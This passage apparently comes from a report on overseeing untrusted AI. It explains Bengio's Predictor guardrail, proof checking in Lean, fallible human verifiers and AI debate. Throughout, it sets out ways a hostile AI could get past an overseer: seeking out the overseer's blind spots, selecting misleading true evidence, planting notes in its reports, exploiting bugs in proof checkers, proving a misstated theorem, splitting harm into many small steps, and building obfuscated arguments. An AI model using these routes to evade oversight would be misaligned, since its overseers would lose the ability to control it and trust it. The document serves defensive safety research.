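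Developers today first train language models to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals, flattering each other and deceiving each other. They then reward the models for answers that people approve of, which favours answers that influence people. Bengio and colleagues think both steps can give a model goals that nobody intended and that may not be visible in what it writes. They would avoid this by training a system only to predict. A good forecaster can predict what a liar will do without being a liar, and a predictor can forecast the results of its own answers without preferring any of them.

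Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that building honesty into AI would also make it safe. In this proposal, "honest" means the system's answers are calibrated and depend only on its prior assumptions, its model and its data, not on the effects the answers would have. A predictor that is honest in this sense can still be mistaken.

#### Claims and facts

Before training, an automated process labels every record as a fact or as something someone said. Direct measurements, the output of executed programs, and proven statements count as facts. The process records nearly everything else as "someone claimed x", along with the source and the date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The Predictor learns that the society said this, and has to separately assign a probability to the claim being true.

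Separating claims from facts would achieve little if the Predictor learned only about claims, so whenever a record contains a claim x, a second component, the Explainer, must include "x is true" among the possible explanations for it. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour explanations that involve facts, because one fact can account for a great deal of data. For example, if a chemical compound really has a certain property, that explains what many papers report about it. A model that treated each paper's claim as a separate event would have to explain each one individually.

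#### The posterior

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign after seeing all the data:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, D_n is the set of n labelled records, and P_0 is the prior. The prior covers a huge range of causal theories of the world and could, for example, favour those with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate the posterior, P_n, exactly, so developers would train a neural network, Q, to approximate it. The training score is zero if Q agrees with P_n on every question and positive otherwise. For harder questions, the Explainer can propose intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof sketch, and Q estimates the probability of each.

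The training process must never favour one version of the Predictor over another based on what happens when people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this requirement consequence invariance. Suppose the Predictor forecasts a fall in a share price and the forecast causes the fall. Developers can't use that success to reward the Predictor or to choose which version to keep. They can include the fall in later training data, but only as an ordinary record of what happened.

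#### The guardrail threshold

The designers choose a harmful event H, such as customer data reaching an unlisted server. The guardrail compares the Predictor's probability of H if the system releases an output with its probability if the system withholds it:

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If Δ is negative, the guardrail counts it as zero. It withholds the output when Δ reaches a threshold α.

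Suppose the invoice company's chance of a leak is 0.1% without the AI's change and 1% with it. Then Δ is about 2.3, and a threshold of 1 would block the change. That threshold blocks any action that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more, however small those odds are to begin with. The threshold is cautious when harm is rare, but much less so when harm is already likely. An action that raised the chance of harm from 50% to 70% would have a Δ of only 0.85, so the guardrail would allow it. Designers therefore need to consider the background risk when they set α.

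### What a plea would count for

LawZero wants to use the Predictor to supervise other companies' AI systems as well as to filter its own answers. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), research director Iulian Serban describes the Predictor analysing another AI's actions, responses and history, and blocking whatever it judges harmful.

An overseer of this kind would treat anything the untrusted AI wrote as evidence about that AI. The invoice company's Predictor would not receive "this change passes every test" as a fact. It would receive "the AI wrote that this change passes every test". Suppose that 2% of changes are harmful, and that the AI writes a particular note with probability a when the change is harmful and b when it is harmless. By Bayes's rule,

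P(harmful | note) = 0.02a / (0.02a + 0.98b).

If the AI would write the note equally often in both cases, a equals b and the probability stays at 2%. A hostile AI can easily claim that its tests pass, so that claim alone barely changes the probability. Suppose instead that the note asks the overseer to skip the files that handle network traffic, and that the AI makes this request for 10% of harmful changes but only 1% of harmless ones. The request then raises the probability of harm to about 17%.

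Unlike the Provenance Gate, this overseer can still learn from a good explanation. If the note points out that a strange-looking function is there to comply with a tax rule, the Predictor can consider both the rule and the code.

But the calculation describes the ideal posterior, and the company would be running a neural network that approximates it. Text that exploits a flaw in the network could change its answer in a way that violates Bayes's rule. Bengio and colleagues expect the labels to give some protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI in the text it reads, because the network would treat an instruction to ignore the rules as only something that somebody wrote. But they leave this defence to future work, and their guarantee doesn't cover it.

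### What the theorem bounds

Theorem 5.26, the main safety result, limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. The increase covers everything the Predictor releases, not just one answer. The theorem states that at every step t of training,

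Pr(the Predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

All the networks that random initialization could produce, before any training, can be sorted by their training score into narrow bands. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. Training may make dangerous networks more common within a band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which it can multiply their share.

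The proof is short. A Predictor at any stage of training belongs to some band, and within that band its chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell. Since this limit holds in every band, it also holds for the average over all of them. If at most one network in a billion were dangerous in every band, and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

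These figures are invented, because nobody can directly calculate the real ones in practice. How reassuring the theorem is therefore depends on the arguments that both numbers are small. For C_bad, Bengio and colleagues rely on consequence invariance. Nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so training does not directly select for dangerous Predictors, although it might still favour them by accident.

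For R_shell, they argue that serious harm takes many errors in the same direction. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 crucial messages to each. A dangerous Predictor would have to wrongly judge all 10,000 messages safe. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

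Bengio and colleagues say that this number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number depends heavily on that assumption. A Predictor might mistake a certain manipulative tone for kindness and misjudge all 10,000 messages for that one reason. If 1% of Predictors made this mistake, the dangerous share would be at least 1%. The researchers reply that a systematic misunderstanding would tend to conflict with other things the Predictor has learned, such as paraphrases and contradictions, and that training would penalize the conflict. This is plausible for crude misunderstandings, but they have not yet tested this prediction about how networks learn.

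To test whether R_shell is small, they propose training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar training scores. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would leave the question open, because the search might have missed dangerous Predictors.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler argument that doesn't need C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the ideal posterior, so if a guardrail that used the ideal posterior would be safe, the real one would be too. Unlike the theorem, which covers every step of training, this argument covers only the end.

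### Where the guarantee stops short of the overseer's job

The theorem addresses the worry that the overseer has hidden goals. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". An overseer also has to withstand an untrusted AI that is trying to get something past it, which is a different problem.

The argument about rare coordinated errors applies only to harms that need many errors, but the invoice company can lose its customers' bank details through one wrong approval. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. This is reasonable if the Predictor's questions arise by chance, because isolated mistakes will seldom add up to a disaster, but a hostile AI would choose the questions. If the Predictor is overconfident about one change in a million, the AI can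 look for such changes and submit only those. The attacker's selection would then coordinate the errors, even though the Predictor has no plan of its own.

The Predictor's accuracy guarantee has the same gap. The guarantee is that, with enough computation, confident errors become rare among the questions the Predictor receives in use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual questions. An attacker who seeks out these questions makes them common. The theorem's definition of a dangerous Predictor could in principle include any whose blind spots a hostile AI would exploit. But then a great many ordinary, imperfect Predictors might count as dangerous, in which case R_shell would no longer be tiny.

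#### Labels and selected evidence

Much depends on the process that labels facts and claims, but Bengio and colleagues specify only what it must achieve, without giving an algorithm. They want it to treat records as claims by default, which is sensible, but an overseer will meet cases that are hard to label. Test results are facts if the invoice company runs the tests itself, but claims if the untrusted AI reports them. A log file might be either, depending on who could edit it. One wrong label could matter a great deal, because a Bayesian reasoner that accepts a false statement as a fact gives no weight to the possibility that it is false. They expect occasional labelling errors and recommend checking the quality of the data and withholding answers when in doubt.

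The evidence could also be misleading even if all the labels were correct. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has selected the training data to make the finished Predictor cause a particular effect. They believe such an attack would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they leave it outside their analysis. An overseer's developers may be able to protect the training data, but they have much less control over the evidence in each case, because the untrusted AI chooses which tests to run and which results to mention. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example steered an ideal reasoner using only true evidence, so approximating the ideal posterior more closely would not solve this problem.

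#### Many small risks and one definition of harm

The guardrail judges outputs one at a time, so it can pass a series of small risks that add up to a large one. If an AI submits 1,000 changes, each of which raises the log-odds of a leak by 0.01, a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would pass them all. If the increases simply add, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds of a leak by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately require the whole series of releases to stay within an overall limit. They suggest a risk budget for a fixed period, but the system's builders would have to show how individual risks combine.

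The company also has to define harm. This is easier with the Predictor than with the gatekeeper, because people can describe harm in ordinary language and the Predictor can consider several interpretations. A vague description could then make the guardrail more cautious. But Bengio and colleagues concede that defining harm well enough to withstand optimization pressure might amount to solving the alignment problem. They add that their theorem holds for whatever definition the designers choose, even an imperfect one. In practice, though, both the Predictor and the gatekeeper need a good definition, because a hostile AI would search for harmful actions that it leaves out.

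### Critics and replies

Some critics question whether the Predictor would report everything it knows. Getting an AI to reveal its real beliefs is known as the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge". In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that the design doesn't fully solve this problem, and argues that the Predictor may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Bengio and colleagues add that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into sentences, and Q estimates a probability for each. A false but attractive explanation should lead to inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes. They admit that the network could hold beliefs it never puts into words. A hidden goal formed among those beliefs would have to produce either suspicious explanations or a long series of coordinated errors, and they expect Predictors that make such errors to be very rare.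 Their reply therefore relies on the theorem's assumption that R_shell is small.

In *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (a co-author of the Predictor paper) object to basing the safety case on honesty. They argue that honesty makes sense only where trust does, and that trusting something means treating it as a person. People rely on an alarm clock, for example, but don't feel betrayed when it fails. So if the Predictor is safe because it is not an agent, it can't also be safe because it is honest. They advise Bengio and colleagues to argue instead that the Predictor is a reliable tool, like a calculator.

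The dispute is partly about the word "honest", which Bengio and colleagues define as calibrated and non-strategic. A tool could be honest in that sense. But people may assume that an honest adviser will warn them about anything important, which the guarantee does not cover. If the company thinks of the Predictor as a tool, it is more likely to ask how often the tool fails and under what conditions. Those questions matter most when a hostile AI is looking for the failures.

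*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the method would fall short in both theory and practice, and that even a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agents. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design partly answers this, because the Predictor models the effects of its own answers. It treats each answer as an outside intervention in the world, so it can forecast the consequences without their influencing its training.

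Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics also fear frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that the new approach need not cost more, that developers could build it in stages, and that the same Predictor could become the basis of a capable agent, which is what most customers want. ARIA's experience suggests that the critics have a point, since progress in frontier AI overtook its plans in under two years. The Predictor also can't simply build on that progress, because the full design doesn't start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing model with their labels and objective as an experiment that could show fairly soon whether the method makes a model more accurate and safer than ordinary training does.

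## Checking proofs supplied by a stronger, untrusted AI

For some claims, people already know how to build an overseer that has only a small chance of accepting a falsehood, whatever an AI tells it, and they can calculate that chance in advance. The overseer doesn't need to be good at spotting misleading arguments, because its verdict depends only on checks that a false claim is very likely to fail.

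### Freivalds' check

Suppose the untrusted AI multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers) and reports the result. The overseer can check the result without repeating the multiplication, using a method that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

The AI claims that C is the product of the two matrices A and B. The overseer flips coins to make a random column r of 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is the product AB, then A(Br) always equals Cr, so any difference proves that C is wrong.

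Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the AI reports (4, 4) and (10, 9). If the coins give r = (0, 1), then A(Br) is (4, 8) and Cr is (4, 9), which exposes the error. If they give r = (1, 0), both sides are (4, 10) and the wrong answer passes. Two of the four possible columns expose the error.

No wrong answer can do better than that. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some entry D_ij that isn't zero. The answer passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, and entry i is

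D_ij × r_j + (a sum that does not involve r_j).

For any fixed results of the other coins, r_j = 0 and r_j = 1 give different totals, so at most one total can be zero. Each round therefore misses an error with probability at most 1/2, and all ten rounds miss it with probability at most 1/1,024.

For matrices of 1,000 rows and columns, each round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or about 3 million multiplications of single numbers. Ten rounds take about 30 million, compared with a billion by the direct method. A hostile AI that could submit a hundred wrong answers would have about a 9% chance that at least one would pass ten rounds. Thirty rounds would take only 90 million multiplications and reduce the chance of each wrong answer passing to less than one in a billion.

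Opening files at random is a much less efficient way to catch errors, because a bad file is caught only by a check that opens it, whereas one wrong entry in a matrix makes at least half of all possible checks fail. The AI has to submit C before the overseer flips the coins, because if it knew the columns in advance, it could design a wrong answer to pass the check.

### Interactive proofs

In Freivalds' check, the AI submits only an answer. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff asked what a weak verifier could check if it could also question the prover. In their model, called an interactive proof, the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier can flip coins but must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the claim. The protocol must be sound and complete.

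*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary written proof to a book, which a reader can check but can't question. Questions add nothing if the prover can predict them, because the prover could then write out the whole conversation beforehand and submit it as a written proof. *iSMC* (2026), a paper on software for verifying systems, points out that interaction adds power only when the verifier uses randomness.

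Many computer scientists were surprised by how much interaction adds to proofs. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that the two classes are the same. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, writes this result as IP = PSPACE.

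An untrusted AI might claim that one player can force a win from a certain position in Reversi, on a board of any size. A written proof might need a reply to every line of play, and the number of lines grows exponentially with the board. Shamir's theorem implies that a verifier with no skill at the game can check the claim in polynomial time by questioning a strong enough prover. The verifier wouldn't have to judge the moves, which avoids Tallinn and Ngo's worry that experts can't tell an AI's blunders from its brilliant moves.

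The main technique behind such results is the sumcheck protocol. Suppose a program has 100 yes-or-no settings, and the AI claims that none of the 2^100 combinations causes a leak. The verifier first turns the program's rules into a polynomial g(x₁, …, x₁₀₀) that equals 1 for a combination that leaks and 0 for one that doesn't. The AI is then claiming that g adds up to 0 over all the combinations. In their arithmetic, both sides keep only the remainders after dividing by a prime p larger than 2^100.

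1. The AI sends a polynomial s₁(X), which is supposed to be the total with the first setting left as an unknown X.
2. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) equals the claimed total. It then picks a random number r₁ below p and asks the AI to justify the value s₁(r₁) as the total when the first setting is r₁.
3. This is a claim of the same kind with one setting fewer, so they repeat the process. After 100 rounds no sum is left, and the verifier calculates g(r₁, …, r₁₀₀) for itself.

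If the claimed total is false, the correct polynomial would fail the check in step 2, so the AI has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. Unless the random number is one of those points, the AI must defend another false claim, and the verifier's own calculation at the end exposes it. With 100 settings and a degree of at most 10 in each, the AI's chance of success is at most 100 × 10 / p, or less than one in 10^27. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) checks the mathematics of this protocol by computer.

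However, an honest AI would have to add up about 10^30 terms to answer the questions. A machine that added a billion billion terms a second would take 40,000 years. A real AI's limits weaken completeness, because an AI that can't do the calculation can't defend a true claim, but they don't weaken soundness. With 40 settings there are only about a trillion combinations, so the AI could do the calculation.

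### Training a model to prove its answers

Developers can train a model to supply a proof with each answer. Amit and others call such systems "self-proving models". Their verifier is a fixed, handwritten program, and training rewards the model when the verifier accepts its proof.

Suppose a model gives 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, with the coefficients 7 and −3 as proof. The verifier checks that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462, and that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any common divisor of 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left-hand side of this equation, and therefore 21, so none can be larger. The verifier can confirm the answer with this arithmetic alone, regardless of how the model found it.

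The verifier's soundness holds against every possible prover, including a model that became deceptive in training. Only completeness depends on training, and developers measure it as the share of typical questions for which the verifier accepts the model's proof. If training goes badly, the model fails to prove some correct answers, but the verifier still rejects its wrong ones.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) notes that this approach depends on a hand-made verifier and proof system, and studies verifiers that are trained networks instead. A trained verifier could handle questions that nobody knows how to write a checking program for. But its soundness would no longer follow from a short mathematical argument, and the untrusted AI could again look for inputs that the network misjudges.

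### Proof assistants

AI has also made the older kind of proof, a fixed text whose reader can't ask the prover questions, much more useful to an overseer. A proof assistant is software that checks a mathematical argument down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) names Lean as the one that mathematicians use most. A Lean user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program, the kernel, accepts each step only if it follows by a fixed rule from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result.

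Eloquence has no effect on Lean's kernel. Comments in a proof never reach it, and a gap in the argument is an error however confident the writing is. The check also uses no randomness, so if the kernel and its rules are sound, the chance of accepting a false theorem is zero.

Writing proofs in this form used to take a great deal of work. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote 13 million lines in eleven days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Anthropic, people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of the Lean, which stated the theorem.

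### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take 197 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

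They could do this quickly because none of their checks required following the argument. They had to confirm that the formal statement was the intended one, that the code proved it without extra assumptions, and that the programs checking the code were reliable.

The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll had published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof appeared, and specialists had examined it. Neither Claude nor Alpöge chose the wording, which matters when the prover may be hostile. The volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

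A Lean proof can also introduce new axioms, so a dishonest prover could add the conclusion as an axiom. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a search of all 175,187 files for unproved assumptions. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Finally, several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The volunteers ran these programs on a plain export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the checks.

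Mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they understood why. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove. An overseer in the same position could have good grounds for approving work that neither it nor its owners understood.

### Checking the checker

A proof that the kernel accepts is only as reliable as the kernel. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. An outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), attributes this to two unrelated programming mistakes, one in each checker. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the report.

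Second checkers help, provided their users keep them up to date. Lawrence Paulson, who helped create a rival proof assistant, thought the episode showed how little they add. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialising in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second checker, had caught every one.

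Lean's developers also wanted a checker that was itself proven sound. Claude wrote one, con-leche, under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) cautions that the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain bugs. The developers therefore made a second version in another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to occur. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

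Claude wrote con-leche, a program that checks proofs written by an AI, but relying on it doesn't require trusting Claude, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. A flaw in that kernel could have let a bad soundness proof through, but a false theorem would then also have to get past nanoda and the other independent checkers.

So far, the danger of an AI exploiting bugs in a proof checker is mostly hypothetical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. An overseer's designers should still expect a hostile AI to try.

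### Proving the wrong thing

Mistakes in the statement are harder to rule out, because no program can check whether it matches what its users meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean includes 0 among these whole numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

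Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would soon discover that slip. A misstatement that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the invoice company asks for a proof that its software never sends customer data to a server on a forbidden list. If the list is empty, the theorem is true of every program, including one that sends the data to a thief.

Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. An AI system from the company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, the statement alone relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI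 had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

A valid formal proof is also no evidence that the explanation accompanying it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an OpenAI model a true theorem about a polynomial, with a proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the written argument was wrong. Similarly, a code change could come with a valid proof that it leaks no data and a covering note full of false claims about everything else. The overseer should accept the theorem but not treat it as a reason to trust the note.

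The company also has to decide which theorem it wants proved. If the untrusted AI chooses, it can prove many true and reassuring theorems and leave out the one that matters, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chose which tests to run.

### Verifiers who make mistakes

The guarantees so far assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly, but people and AI overseers built from neural networks make mistakes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out which guarantees still hold when the verifier is a fallible person questioning a language model.

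Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person does it correctly, and let c be the smallest chance that the person does it correctly. In the worst case a bungled check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

For one round of Freivalds' check, q is 0.5. If the person is 99% reliable, q̄ is 0.505.

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and any failed check ends the review with a rejection. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below δ, the person accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ. For δ = 5%, the score must reach 20. Each pass multiplies it by about 1.98, so the person needs five passes.

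The soundness theorem limits the model's chance of ever getting a false claim accepted to at most δ, however it adapts its answers. The proof treats the review as a bet. When the claim is false, the score is multiplied by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise falls to zero, so it can't grow on average. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair or unfavorable game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because a better chance would make the average payout more than $1.

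Under the completeness theorem, if an honest model gives an adequate answer in each round with probability at least a, then over K rounds the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)^K. If a and c are both 99%, the probability of acceptance over five rounds is at least 90%.

Extra checks therefore reduce the risk of accepting false claims but increase the risk of rejecting true ones. If the person required ten passes, the bound on accepting a false claim would fall from 3.3% to about 0.1%, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a true one would fall from 90% to 82%. A tired reviewer would do worse still, because c would fall during the review.

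Splitting a task into small checks can still be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues compare a person who does five rounds of Freivalds' check with one who spends the same total effort multiplying the matrices directly. The goal is to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. The person doing the small checks accepts 3.3% of false claims and 91.1% of true ones. The person multiplying directly accepts 6.2% and 93.8%, missing the first target because mistakes are more likely in a long calculation. But the researchers assumed how hard each task is rather than measuring it. If they halve the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication, it meets both targets.

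Small checks work badly when each covers little of the claim. In another of their examples, a model claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, and an organizer checks one of 100 requirements at random in each round. A single clash has only a 1% chance of coming up in each round. If the organizer does each check correctly 90% of the time, it takes more than 300 rounds to get the chance of missing the clash below 5%, so checking all 100 requirements in turn would be quicker.

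Persuasion can also affect c. The soundness theorem needs c to hold against every possible model, including one that tells the truth but presents it in a way that makes the person more likely to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate is no evidence for such a bound, and they offer no method for finding one. A hand-written program avoids this problem because the model's presentation can't make it add up wrongly. For a person or a neural network, someone would have to establish c separately, which would mean solving most of the original problem of proving that an overseer can resist persuasion.

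The researchers also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another and accepted or rejected its answer. These verifiers followed no prescribed checks, so the theorems don't apply to them. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 198 hard science questions. The answers Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers, Haiku accepted 6% to 9% of them.

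The same pair did poorly on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, did better overall, accepting 73% of right answers, but it also accepted 37% of wrong ones, which is still far too many for an overseer. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder answers, in which case questioning Sonnet for longer wouldn't have helped.

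### Which claims qualify

All these methods need a precise claim and a known way to check it. "This code compiles to its specification" qualifies if both the code and the specification are in a formal language. De Moura gives a similar example, in which an AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

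Even this theorem covers only part of what people want from compression software, since a program that never made any file smaller could satisfy it. Users would have to ask separately for speed and small files, both of which they can measure.

The claim "This plan is good for people" can't be checked this way, because nobody has a complete list of requirements from which to draw random checks, or a set of axioms from which "good" follows. Zhang and colleagues exclude personal preferences, creative work and contested judgments from their guarantees for this reason. People could write a formal definition of a good plan and demand a proof that the plan meets it, but they would then depend on the definition, as ARIA's gatekeeper depends on its specification. Debate is partly an attempt to extend checking to claims that rest on human judgment.

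Many real decisions mix the two kinds of claim. The invoice company could demand a proof that the AI's change sends no customer data to unlisted servers, provided the AI writes the code in a form that allows one. The company could time the billing run on its own. If the same change introduces a new rule for late fees, Lean could confirm that the code applies the rule as written. But the overseer would have to weigh the AI's arguments about whether the rule is fair to customers without any such guarantee.

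## Debate between two AIs before a weaker judge

An overseer would find it easier to judge whether the late-fee rule is fair if a second AI, as capable as the one that wrote the rule, earned a reward for showing where the first AI's argument goes wrong. The overseer would then only have to recognise a lie once the second AI had pointed it out.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other before a weaker judge. The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an AI trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth, even if a lone speaker could easily mislead the judge.

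### The original game

Two AIs, usually called Alice and Bob, receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then the judge decides which AI said the most true and useful things. Whatever one wins, the other loses. Unlike lawyers, they aren't assigned sides, so both may give the same answer. Once the AIs are trained, developers can use their answers without running the debate.

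Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might feel sure after any of these statements and still be wrong, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Each reply attacks the previous statement, so the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments instead of covering them all. A debater who leaves the path loses. For example, if Alice responds to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she has conceded that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

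In the same way, a short debate can settle a very long calculation. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 prime numbers below 16, when there are 6. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 4 below 8 and 2 from 8 to 15, so at least one of her counts must be false for them to add up to 7. She says 4 and 3. Bob challenges the 3, and Alice has to divide it between 8–11 and 12–15, which each contain one prime. She says 1 and 2, and Bob challenges the 2. Two more splits leave Alice claiming that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is divisible by 3, so Alice loses.

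The judge only had to add a few small numbers and check one of them. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about all the numbers up to 2^100 would take 100 rounds.

Irving and colleagues use a formula to describe what each extra statement adds. Let H be the judge's verdict. If Alice makes a statement x about question q and Bob replies with y, Alice can be sure of winning when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

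The first debater can win if there is a statement that holds up for every possible reply. Longer debates add more layers of "there is" and "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, perfect play before a suitable polynomial-time judge gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE.

The second debater matters when a question depends on human judgment. Shamir showed that a single prover can convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. But the sumcheck protocol starts by turning the rules of the problem into a polynomial, and nobody can do that with a person's sense of whether a fee is fair. Theorists model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023)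 point out that IP = PSPACE fails when a computation can consult a black box. Competing debaters avoid this problem because they can narrow their dispute to a question that the judge can answer directly.

The judge also has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a decision that would take a computer about a million elementary logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that step and 3 more for its two inputs and its result.

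Both results assume that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he always knew which half contained the lie. A real AI has limited computing power, so it may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often exploit this. In their tests, human debaters found ways to build arguments with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. Such an argument is called obfuscated when both sides know it has a flaw but neither can feasibly find it.

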